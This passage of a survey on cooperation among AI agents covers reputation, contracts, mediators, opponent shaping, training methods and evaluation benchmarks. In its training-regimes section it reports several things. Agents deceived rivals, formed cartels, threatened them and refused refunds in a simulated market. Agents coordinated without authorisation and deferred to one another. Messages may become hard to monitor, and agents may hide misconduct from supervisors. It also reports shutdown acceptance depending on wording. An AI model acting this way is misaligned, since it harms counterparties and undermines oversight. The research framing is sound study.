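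Hu and colleagues' second argument is that reputation requires a being that persists and minds being punished. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a language model keeps no internal state between calls, so software has to rebuild the agent from text each time. Hu and colleagues conclude that a bad rating teaches the agent nothing lasting, because its weights stay the same and its operator can delete any note about the punishment.

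The calculation at the well requires only that whoever decides how the agent behaves will lose later by cheating now. Farm A remains at the well when it replaces its agent, so if B's agent keeps its records under farm A's name, farm A has a reason to install an agent that holds back. Hu and colleagues accept that operators can be penalized in today's commercial services, but they expect this to fail as agents hire other agents in long chains and some agents run without an owner. Their case is therefore strongest in anonymous open markets and much weaker where a known company is accountable for its agents.

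Early evidence from one such market supports them. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register an agent and collect public ratings for it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that most registered identities had no working agent behind them, and that people were using fake identities to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains examined. It recommends accepting a rating only if the rater can prove that the transaction took place, and making scores more expensive to influence as the stakes rise.

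Experiments with recent models provide mixed evidence on whether AI agents care about their reputation. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* describes a simulation in which models earned fictional credits to stay in operation. When told that future partners would see their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave other models more credits, while Claude Fable 5.1, which was already generous, changed little. This is some evidence that models respond to reputation, at least within a single prompt. But GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted being shut down so that an exact duplicate could receive 10,000 credits if the prompt called the duplicate its "continuation", and almost never if the prompt called it a "fork". If changing one word can determine whether an agent regards a future as its own, rewards in that future are a weak incentive for it to keep a promise.

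Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its configuration, so that changing the model, instructions, tools or memory resets its reputation. They would also monitor agents in real time and stop any that departed from their declared behaviour. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which a new model version cancels earlier evidence and requires a new check. It is hard to decide how large a change should trigger a reset. No agent could build up a record if every new memory counted, but an operator could change the instructions unnoticed if only a new model did.

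A test of behaviour might help to decide whether an agent should keep its old record after its underlying model is replaced. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) defines identity drift as a change in behaviour after such a replacement that exceeds the variation seen when the same model is reloaded. An agent that showed no such drift could reasonably keep its record, though the test would cover only the kinds of decision someone had thought to check.

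### Contracts and mediators

A contract can work even if the parties never meet again. Instead of a planner charging a fee of 2.5 for pumping freely, the two farms could agree on a fine of the same size themselves. Any fine above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other agent does, because pumping freely earns an agent an extra 2 when the other holds back and an extra 1 when the other pumps freely too. With a fine between 1 and 2, each agent would want to pump freely if the other held back but hold back if the other pumped freely, which turns the dilemma into a game of chicken.

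The threshold is the same if the fine goes to the other farm. If both agents pump freely, the payments cancel out and each is left with 1. If only one does, the other collects the fine. When the contract binds only once both farms have signed, signing carries no risk, because each farm gets 3 if both sign and nothing changes if only one does.

In practice, somebody has to detect the breach and collect the fine. If a meter catches free pumping only half the time, the average fine is half the stated one, so the stated fine has to exceed 4. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tamper-proof sensor recordings could serve as evidence, and that "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could remove the need for a central authority. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026. A client deposits payment for a task in advance and an evaluator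 decides whether to release or refund it, so the parties still have to trust the evaluator.

A fine also has to matter to whoever chooses the action. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) observe in *Teaming Up with AI* that carefully designed pay can align human workers with an employer's goals, but that how an AI agent responds to incentives is less clear and depends on its training. A fine may therefore work mainly by giving the owner, who pays it, a reason to change the agent.

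Mediation requires no fines. A mediator is a third party that offers to act for anyone who delegates to it, and announces its plan in advance. At the well, it could plan to hold back for both farms if both delegate, and to pump freely for a farm that delegates alone. The table shows what farm A earns.

| Farm A's choice | B delegates | B holds back | B pumps freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
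| Hold back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Pump freely | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the other farm delegates too. The mediator works by making each farm's restraint conditional on the other's, which neither agent could do alone. It has no power to punish and creates no new wealth. Navigation apps could play this role in traffic by coordinating the routes of all the drivers who let them choose the road. The drivers would have to trust the app to follow its announced plan.

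### Programs that read each other

Software can make conditional promises by showing its code, which people cannot do. Moshe Tennenholtz named this idea program equilibrium in 2004. Each farm submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose A's program is "hold back if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise pump freely". If B submits the same program, both hold back and earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program pumps freely and B earns at most 1. Neither farm gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the farms meet only once.

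The rule is fragile, because two programs that differ by a comma will not cooperate. A more tolerant program would run the other program to see what it does, then copy its choice. But if both programs do this, neither ever finishes. The loop ends if each program holds back 5% of the time without running the other, and otherwise runs the other and copies its choice. Two such programs always stop eventually, and always hold back. Against a program that always pumps freely, such a program would hold back only 5% of the time, so the free pumper would earn 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far less than 3.

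Language models are a poor fit for this scheme because nobody can yet predict how a model will behave by reading its billions of numerical weights, and companies rarely publish their models' weights and instructions. Cooperation based on similarity requires less information. Agents see only a measure of how alike they are, and each follows a rule such as "cooperate if we differ by less than a certain amount". If an agent changed its rule to exploit its partner, the two would become less similar, and the partner would stop cooperating.

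An agent might also treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Suppose it thinks the partner will make the same choice with probability p. Holding back then earns 3p on average, and pumping freely earns p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Holding back earns more on average if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is valid under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, which recommends pumping freely because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and pumping freely earns more whatever the other has chosen.

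*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* tests whether models cooperate with copies of themselves when given a reason to. The models were told that the simulation would run many times and that their score would be a model's average credits, which makes helping their own copies worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Only Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its copies above credits for other models. Similarity does not yet seem to be a dependable basis for cooperation between language models, even when they are told about it.

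### Comparing the devices

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these devices on the same six language models. These were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each was told to maximise its own points.

The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a public good, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other by a dollar until both name $2.

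In the repetition and reputation games, the chance of another round was 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds. In the reputation games, partners changed every round. One version showed players only their current partner's record, and the other also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the mediation and contract games, the models proposed terms and voted on which proposal to use. The researchers ran every possible match-up three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions. They scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

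| Device | Average over all match-ups | After users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gain users and the others lose them. With no device, this competition removed the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, competition made cooperation almost universal, because the models that dropped out were mostly those that failed to use the device. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

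Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all four devices can support full cooperation in equilibrium, given a high enough chance of another round and, for reputation, the fuller records. The large differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used each device. The models used reputation especially badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Players in this experiment could not change their names, so the results point to a different weakness from the one Hu and colleagues describe.

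Contracts succeeded in an experiment where payments were automatic, the mediator always kept to its plan, and using either mechanism was free. A real contract would do less well wherever breaches are hard to detect or fines hard to collect. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues comment that Claude could be "overly nice". The models are also about a year old. Even so, they needed no goodwill to reach these results and mostly justified cooperating by their own interest, which is encouraging for anyone who has to deal with agents that serve other people.

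### Institutions for agents

Some institution has to keep the records, run the mediators and enforce the contracts. These institutions range from informal norms to courts. Norms often come first, as Dafoe and colleagues illustrate with file-sharing networks. Users first refused files to people who shared none of their own, and designers later built the rule into the software to limit service to those people. Norms can become hard to change once many agents rely on them.

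Identity systems are an obvious place to start, since a track record is useless if nobody knows whose it is. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, with identity among its priorities. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends replacing a single reputation score with signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work. An agent could then no longer use a reputation earned on easy jobs to win a dangerous one. Less trusted agents would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, and would gain freedom as their records improved.

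Courts need somebody to hold responsible. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run and humans own. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, so it would have assets to pay a fine. Hu and colleagues object that this changes who is liable without making the agent itself bear the consequences of its reputation. Changing who is liable would be enough for the farms at the well, provided the owners controlled what their agents did.

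*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing whole markets for agents. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users, one who cares most about the beach and one who cares most about public transport. The assistants bid in a special currency, and the one that gives way receives compensation, which it can spend on something its user wants more. Both users gain because they care about different things. The market would also pass credit back along the chain of agents that helped complete a job, so that each builds a reputation for what it contributed.

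Every user would start with the same amount of the currency, to keep rich users or those with better agents from winning everything. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" for a division of resources is that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users each start with 100 credits. One pays 60 for a beach room and keeps 40, and the other pays 30 for a room near the station and keeps 70. The division fails the test if the first user would rather have the station room and 70 credits.

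Equal budgets do not guarantee equal bargaining ability. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and acknowledge that these assistants might also bid more cleverly. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need another way to have their preferences counted.

The proposal's other main concern is how closely the agents' market is connected to the ordinary economy. In 2010, automated trading helped cause a "flash crash", in which share prices collapsed within minutes. A separate currency and controls on exchange might keep a similar failure among AI agents from spreading, but complete isolation would make the market useless, since its purpose is to obtain things that people want. Tomašev and colleagues add that no single company or government can set the degree of separation, because it depends on everybody's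 choices. Each firm may want its own agents to trade freely even if everyone would be safer with barriers. The institution's designers would therefore have to solve a cooperation problem of their own, and Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, open agent economy to emerge by default.

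## How can cooperative abilities be trained?

Contracts, mediators and reputations are useful only to agents that know how to use them, and language models often don't. A programmer could write a good rule for a simple game like the one at the well, but modern AI agents mostly learn their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The agent's policy is its current way of choosing actions, and an episode is one complete run of a game or task. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at the same time.

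### Why separate learners stop cooperating

Suppose each pump agent learns by trial and error from its own farm's earnings. A's agent currently holds back with probability x, and B's with probability y. Farm A then earns on average

3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

A's agent learns by working out how this amount changes with x when y is fixed. The rate of change is −(1 + y), which is negative for every possible y, so each learning step makes A's agent less likely to hold back. The same happens to B's agent. If both start by holding back half the time, each farm earns 2.25 at first but only 1 once learning has finished. Lowering x by 0.01 raises farm A's earnings by at most 0.02 and reduces farm B's earnings by at least 0.03, but A's agent doesn't take B's loss into account when it learns.

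Repeating the game makes conditional cooperation possible, but agents that learn separately rarely learn it. At the start both act more or less at random, so B's agent treats A's agent no better when it holds back, and A's agent learns that holding back brings no benefit. By the time either could discover reciprocity, the other has usually stopped cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes two underlying difficulties. Repeated games have many equilibria, some of them bad, and nothing guides the learners towards a good one. Standard methods also assume a stable environment, but here the environment includes another agent that keeps changing.

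Researchers have known since the 1990s that small neural networks learn to defect in this way. Language models might do better, since they have been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness and trust. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training open models from several families on three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the options renamed A and B to disguise the game, every model at first earned more than it would have from mutual defection, then drifted towards defection.

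The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split, a game with conversation. Two players divide ten coins after each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If both demand all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the winning hand always took all ten, each player would average 50 per round. The trained models told each other their hands honestly, but both still demanded all ten coins.

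### Changing the rewards

One remedy is to reward every agent for the group's total earnings. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way averaged 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But against the greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. The public-spirited pump agents had the same weakness.

A milder change is to make agents dislike unequal results. According to *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), Hughes and colleagues built this "inequity aversion" into rewards in 2018. In a simple version, an agent loses β points of reward for every point by which it out-earns its partner, and α points for every point by which it falls behind. At the well, if the other agent holds back, pumping freely is worth 5 − 5β and holding back is still worth 3, so the agent holds back when β is above 0.4. If the other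 agent pumps freely, holding back is worth −5α and pumping freely is worth 1, so the agent pumps freely too rather than be exploited. This turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, where learners can still end up in the bad equilibrium of both pumping freely.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fitted a formula containing both terms to choices in three economic games. They estimated β at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for human participants. These estimates describe behaviour and do not show that GPT-4o feels guilt, but they do suggest that ordinary training can leave a model with something like a reshaped reward, which further training for profit may then remove.

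Sharing rewards is more natural when all the agents work for one principal, but it makes credit harder to assign. If a team receives a single reward at the end, an agent that contributed nothing gets as much as the one that did the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a pair of language model agents that solved mathematics problems together, one planning and the other carrying out the steps. It measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to what that agent had just written and recording how much the next step changed.

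Both agents had considerable influence before training, but afterwards the second agent often left its turn blank or copied the plan, and the pair's score on a standard test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This was partly because the training formula divided the learning signal by the number of turns. Each turn of a successful two-turn attempt got half the signal, while each turn of a successful four-turn attempt got a quarter. Training therefore favoured short exchanges, and exchanges in which one agent does nothing tend to be short. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, rewarded agents for influencing later steps, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. After these changes, the score rose to 78.4.

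Another way to assign credit to an agent is to compare the team's result with the result when that agent is absent, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does. If a pair of agents solves a problem 80% of the time and one of them alone solves it 70% of the time, the other gets credit for the 10-point difference. The method often improved pairs of reasoning agents, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

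### Learning to work with strangers

Even agents with identical rewards may cooperate badly with unfamiliar partners. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself and can develop conventions that a stranger wouldn't know, such as always leaving onions on a particular counter. Training with a varied population of partners makes the agent more robust. But the resulting policy may work tolerably with most partners without working well with any of them, and retraining for each new partner can take thousands of episodes.

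*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adapts to new partners without retraining. The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. The researchers created cooks with hidden preferences, such as a dislike of standing still or of picking up dishes, and trained an ideal teammate for each one. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on records of 36 such pairs to predict what the ideal teammate would do next. This Coordination Transformer starts with no information about a new partner. After each episode, it adds the record to its input, keeping the last five, while its weights stay fixed. This is in-context learning, the way a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

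The Coordination Transformer averaged 69 points with unfamiliar artificial partners in five kitchens, against 56 for the best alternative. It was no better than simpler methods in a kitchen where the cooks could mostly work separately, but much better in one with several recipes that required close coordination. On average it achieved 57% of what an ideal teammate would have. In a trial with 36 people, it averaged 63.5 points against 53.0 for the next best agent, and half the participants chose it as their favourite partner. Participants rated it only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up, at 3.1 against 2.9.

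The agent kept improving over roughly its first 15 episodes with a new partner. When Wang and colleagues suddenly replaced the partner, the agent took one to six episodes to recover. Remembering more than five episodes made it perform worse, probably because older episodes no longer reflected the partner's current behavior. Performance also depended on the variety of training partners, falling by 24% when their number was cut from 36 to 12. This method addresses miscoordination, since both cooks want soup. When interests conflict, an agent that adapts perfectly to whatever its partner does may be easy to exploit.

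### Shaping what others learn

An agent can also take into account that its partner is learning. Suppose A's agent holds back with probability p if B's agent held back the day before, and with probability q if B's agent pumped freely. Holding back today lowers farm B's payoff by up to 2, but it raises the chance that A's agent holds back tomorrow by p − q, and A's agent holding back is worth at least 3 to farm B. If the chance of another day is 0.8, holding back is sure to benefit farm B once 0.8 × 3 × (p − q) exceeds 2, or p − q exceeds about 0.83. An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so it has no reason to create this gap between p and q while the partner is not yet reciprocating. A learner that expects its partner to learn has a reason to create it, because the partner will learn to hold back in response. Researchers call this way of influencing a partner's learning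 opponent shaping.

Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). If V(a, b) is the reward an agent expects when its own policy is a and its partner's is b, an ordinary learner changes a to raise V(a, b). A LOLA agent changes a to raise V(a, b + Δb), where Δb is the partner's predicted next learning step, which depends on a. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, but they needed to know how their partner learned. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a successor, M-FOS (2022), that shaped its partners without an explicit model of how they learned.

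Meulemans and colleagues developed a more accurate rule for the same purpose, the learning-aware policy gradient. The agent plays a long series of games against a partner that updates its policy after each one. Since learners usually update from a batch of games, the agent plays n copies of each game side by side. The rule gives each action the credit

(reward from the rest of this game + rewards from all later games in all n copies) / n

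and makes the action more likely in proportion. Later games in every copy count because the partner learns from the whole batch, so one action can change how it behaves in all of them. M-FOS gave too much weight to the current game, which drowned out the small effect of each action on the partner's learning.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the new rule first learned to extort ordinary learners. They rewarded the partner just enough to keep it cooperating, while cooperating less themselves. When two such agents met, each one's attempts at extortion taught the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating fully. This worked only if the training population also contained ordinary learners. When every agent was learning-aware, none could watch another learn, and they all defected. Agents with the same kind of network also ended up defecting when Meulemans and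 colleagues trained them with M-FOS.

The analysis also explains why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. With the longer lookahead, each agent tried to extort the other and neither gave in.

Meulemans and colleagues also tried a game that requires longer sequences of actions. Two players pick apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean, and each would prefer the other to clean it. They can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Learning-aware agents earned more together than agents trained with older methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less. When paired with ordinary learners, learning-aware agents left more of the cleaning to their partners, but the ordinary learners still earned more than when paired with agents trained with older methods.

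The special rule may not be necessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation using standard reinforcement learning and a varied set of opponents. Their agents played half their episodes against another learning agent and half against simple programs whose probability of cooperating after each outcome was chosen at random. The agents did not know which opponent they were facing, so they had to identify it from its behaviour and adapt within the 100-round episode. Because they adapted, other learners could shape their behaviour. When agents tried to extort each other, they again ended up cooperating.

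Cooperation collapsed when Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, and also when they told each agent which type of opponent it faced. An agent that already knows its opponent's type has no need to adapt during play, so its opponent can't teach it anything. This counts against proposals to give every AI agent a verifiable identity, although an identity that reveals only past conduct would leave agents more to infer than the labels in this experiment did. The result comes from small networks in a single game.

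Newer methods still exploit weaker learners. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a network discover its own learning rule, using only what an agent can observe. By the end of a series of prisoner's dilemmas, ordinary learners cooperated with the resulting agent in 92.9% of rounds, while it cooperated in 16.4%. It cooperated with copies of itself in 99.8% of final rounds, but Lee and colleagues had credited each copy with the pair's average earnings during training, which may explain much of that cooperation. In a more complex game with coins on a grid, the discovered rule was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

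Differentiating through a partner's learning, as LOLA does, is impractical for large language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's usual result. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + β × R × A₂,

where A₂ is the action's advantage for the partner, R is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages (with recent ones counting most), and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and gains the partner 3, and β is 0.5. If things have been going well for the agent and R is 2, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, so training reinforces the generous action. If R is −2, the total is −4, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help partners who have treated it well and to stop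 helping those who have not.

In Trust-and-Split, a small Qwen model trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 when playing a copy of itself, compared with 27.5 for greedy agents. It earned 26.2 against greedy agents, who earned 30.0, so it lost little. It also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent. These agents learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment model, but they learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

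The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a different model family ended in malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agents' rewards, which competing companies might not share.

### What different training regimes may teach language models

AI companies already train language models to work with other agents, mostly to complete larger tasks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) considers which habits this training might teach. The table combines that analysis with the experimental evidence.

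| Regime | What earns reward | Possible unwanted habit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as subagents | Doing what a coordinating agent assigns | Deferring to other agents when it should not | A developer's explanation of one incident |
| Groups with a shared reward | The group's final result | Leaving the work to others | Measured |
| Groups with individual credit | An agent's apparent contribution | Claiming credit and hiding work from teammates | Conjecture |
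| Competition | Doing well against rivals | Lying, threats and price-fixing | Observed, and gone after a change in training |
| Moral reasoning | Choices or arguments that a judge approves | Arguing well without acting accordingly | Conjecture |

The only multi-agent training that companies have publicly described is subagent training. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another when they coordinated without authorisation, in an episode the company described in August 2026. The explanation is plausible and comes from people with access to the details, but no published experiment compares models with and without the training. Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission, and Anderson thinks it would help to know whether they had similar training. If deference comes from one kind of training, developers can change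 it, but it would be more worrying if models learned it as a generally useful strategy. Anderson also suspects that limits on how much subagents may write push them towards compressed messages that people cannot easily monitor.

Individual credit is supposed to prevent the free-riding that Zhang and colleagues measured, but it also gives agents a reason to appear useful. In Anderson's example, automated researchers can see one another's work. If training rewards whichever one makes the best contribution, they might learn to disguise their work so that others cannot build on it first. We don't know whether the counterfactual method has this effect, but it would at least reward agents when the team does better with them than without them.

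The most direct evidence is about competitive training. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents. When the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence that the training was responsible, but it doesn't show how much each kind contributed. Anderson also worries that agents trained to resist manipulation will resist correction by people, but this is conjecture.

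Anderson thinks that adding a second model to punish bad behaviour is not a complete solution. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward, supervised agents have an incentive to do it more subtly. Advantage Alignment avoids some of this pressure by also reinforcing reciprocity during training, but Piche and colleagues tested it only on two-player games.

### "What if everybody did that?"

Developers can also try to teach universalisation, a way of reasoning that favours cooperation. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) defines it as imagining a world in which everyone feels free to do what one is considering, and judging the action wrong if things would go badly in that world. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) applies the idea to language model agents that fish in the same lake. If every agent took as many fish as it could, the fish would soon be gone. The researchers added a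 reminder of this to each agent's memory, which changes its reasoning temporarily but doesn't train it.

Lu and colleagues express universalisation as a formula. An agent gives weight 1 − κ to what it expects to earn and weight κ to what it would earn if the other party followed the same strategy. At the well, if A's agent expects B's to hold back, holding back is worth 3 and pumping freely is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so it holds back if κ is above 0.5. If it expects B's agent to pump freely, holding back is worth 3κ and pumping freely is worth 1, so it holds back if κ is above one third. An agent with κ above 0.5 therefore holds back even when it knows that the other will cheat.

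This makes it as easy to exploit as an agent trained on total earnings, unless it can universalise a conditional rule. Suppose A's agent moves first and B's agent sees what it did. B's agent could adopt the rule "hold back unless the other has pumped freely". If everybody followed that rule and held back when moving first, nobody would ever pump freely, so the rule passes the test just as unconditional restraint does, and it loses less against a cheat. How easily an agent can be exploited therefore depends a lot on how it describes what it is about to do.

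Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on examples) to create one version with this moral preference and another that was purely selfish. The two then set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. When the instructions implicitly encouraged collusion, both charged more than the competitive price, but the moral version charged less than the selfish one. The original GPT-4o charged the most. When the instructions encouraged competition, the moral version priced below the competitive level.

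Customers would welcome this, but it does not seem to follow from the formula. A seller that considers only what it would earn if both sellers charged the same price should favour a high price. The fine-tuned model may have learned a broader idea of decency from its examples, one that includes the buyers. That helped in this case, but it also means that training a model on a precise moral formula does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

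*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares two further ways to teach moral reasoning, both of which use reinforcement learning. One adds a moral score for the agent's action to its earnings in the game. The other adds a score that a second language model gives the agent's reasoning. This second model also checks whether the reasoning supports the action and deducts points for attempts to game the score, but the researchers had not checked its verdicts against people's moral judgements. In *MoralReason* (2025), rewards for reasoning raised a model's agreement with duty-based ethics on unfamiliar dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.657. Agreement then declined as training continued, and virtue ethics was difficult to teach with the same method.

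The psychologist Sydney Levine has studied universalisation (asking what would happen if everybody did something) in children and adults. Levine is now working with Michael Muthukrishna, a researcher on cultural evolution, to find out which human mechanisms help groups of AI agents cooperate. Their project page, the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), mostly describes planned work, but it also reports that leading models changed a moral judgement in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. Two agents that both use universalisation could therefore reach opposite answers if they receive the same facts in different orders.

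## How can cooperative ability be measured?

An agent's score in a cooperation game depends heavily on its partners, so a tester's choice of partners can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose the game at the well has a 0.8 chance of continuing after each day, so that a match lasts five days on average. Against a partner that always holds back, an agent that always pumps freely expects 25 points and an agent that plays tit-for-tat expects 15. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the free pumper expects only 9 points, while tit-for-tat still expects 15. In a test that mixes the two kinds of partner, the free pumper scores higher if more than 37.5% of them always hold back, since 25a + 9(1 − a) equals 15 when a is 0.375.

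A high score may also come from exploiting partners. The free pumper earns 25 points and its partner earns nothing, while tit-for-tat and the same partner earn 30 between them. An agent may hold back because it cares about the other farm, expects something in return, or is responding to a cue in its instructions. These causes would lead to different behaviour if, for example, somebody announced that today was the last day.

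### Testing agents with strangers

Melting Pot, a collection of simple video-game worlds from DeepMind, was an early attempt to deal with the influence of partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, divide each test into a substrate, which is the physical world and its rules, and a background population of agents that the researchers have trained in advance. Developers can train their own agents, called focal agents, on the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents don't meet the background population until the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that without this separation, researchers may mistake agents' growing familiarity with one another for progress.

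The proportion of focal agents to strangers matters too. A manufacturer of self-driving cars, for example, doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In Melting Pot's resident mode, focal agents outnumber strangers, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join them. In visitor mode, strangers are the majority, and a focal agent has to adopt their conventions. In a third mode, every player is a copy of one policy, which tests what would happen if everyone followed it.

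Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on 21 substrates and tested them in about 85 scenarios. They also trained versions that received the group's average reward instead of their own. In a stag hunt, two of the group-rewarded versions scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but scored much closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game about cleaning a shared river, only group-rewarded agents did significantly better than random.

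The main score is the average reward per focal agent, which leaves out the rewards of the strangers they play with. Leibo and colleagues measured those too, and found that strangers generally received more reward alongside group-rewarded agents. An agent with a mediocre main score can therefore still benefit the strangers it plays with.

### Cooperative intelligence as an average

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* adapts this approach to language models. A scenario G combines a substrate, a strategy for the background players, and either resident or visitor mode. An agent with policy π gets a score s(G, π) in each one. With n scenarios that count equally, its cooperative intelligence is

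C(π) = [s(G₁, π) + s(G₂, π) + ... + s(Gₙ, π)] / n.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines the measure for populations of agents in much the same way, but weights some scenarios more heavily than others.

Whether the formula measures cooperation depends on the choice of scenarios, which should include only those where an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. In the well example, a match against a partner that always holds back fails this condition, because the free pumper earns 25 without cooperating, but a match against tit-for-tat meets it, because the free pumper earns 9 and a cooperator earns 15.

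The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* instead requires promoting social welfare in the definition itself. The two definitions agree only if the designers choose scenarios well. If a scenario lets an agent gain at others' expense, doing so raises C(π) and lowers social welfare. An average can also hide uneven performance. An agent that scores 0.8 with its own kind and 0.2 with strangers gets the same 0.5 as one that scores 0.5 everywhere.

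### The Concordia contest

Concordia is software for running simulations in which language model agents describe in words what they want to do. Another language model, the game master, decides what happens, much as in a tabletop role-playing game. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference used five families of Concordia scenarios.

| Scenario family | Possible joint gain | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
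| Pub coordination | Friends spend the evening together | They prefer different pubs, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
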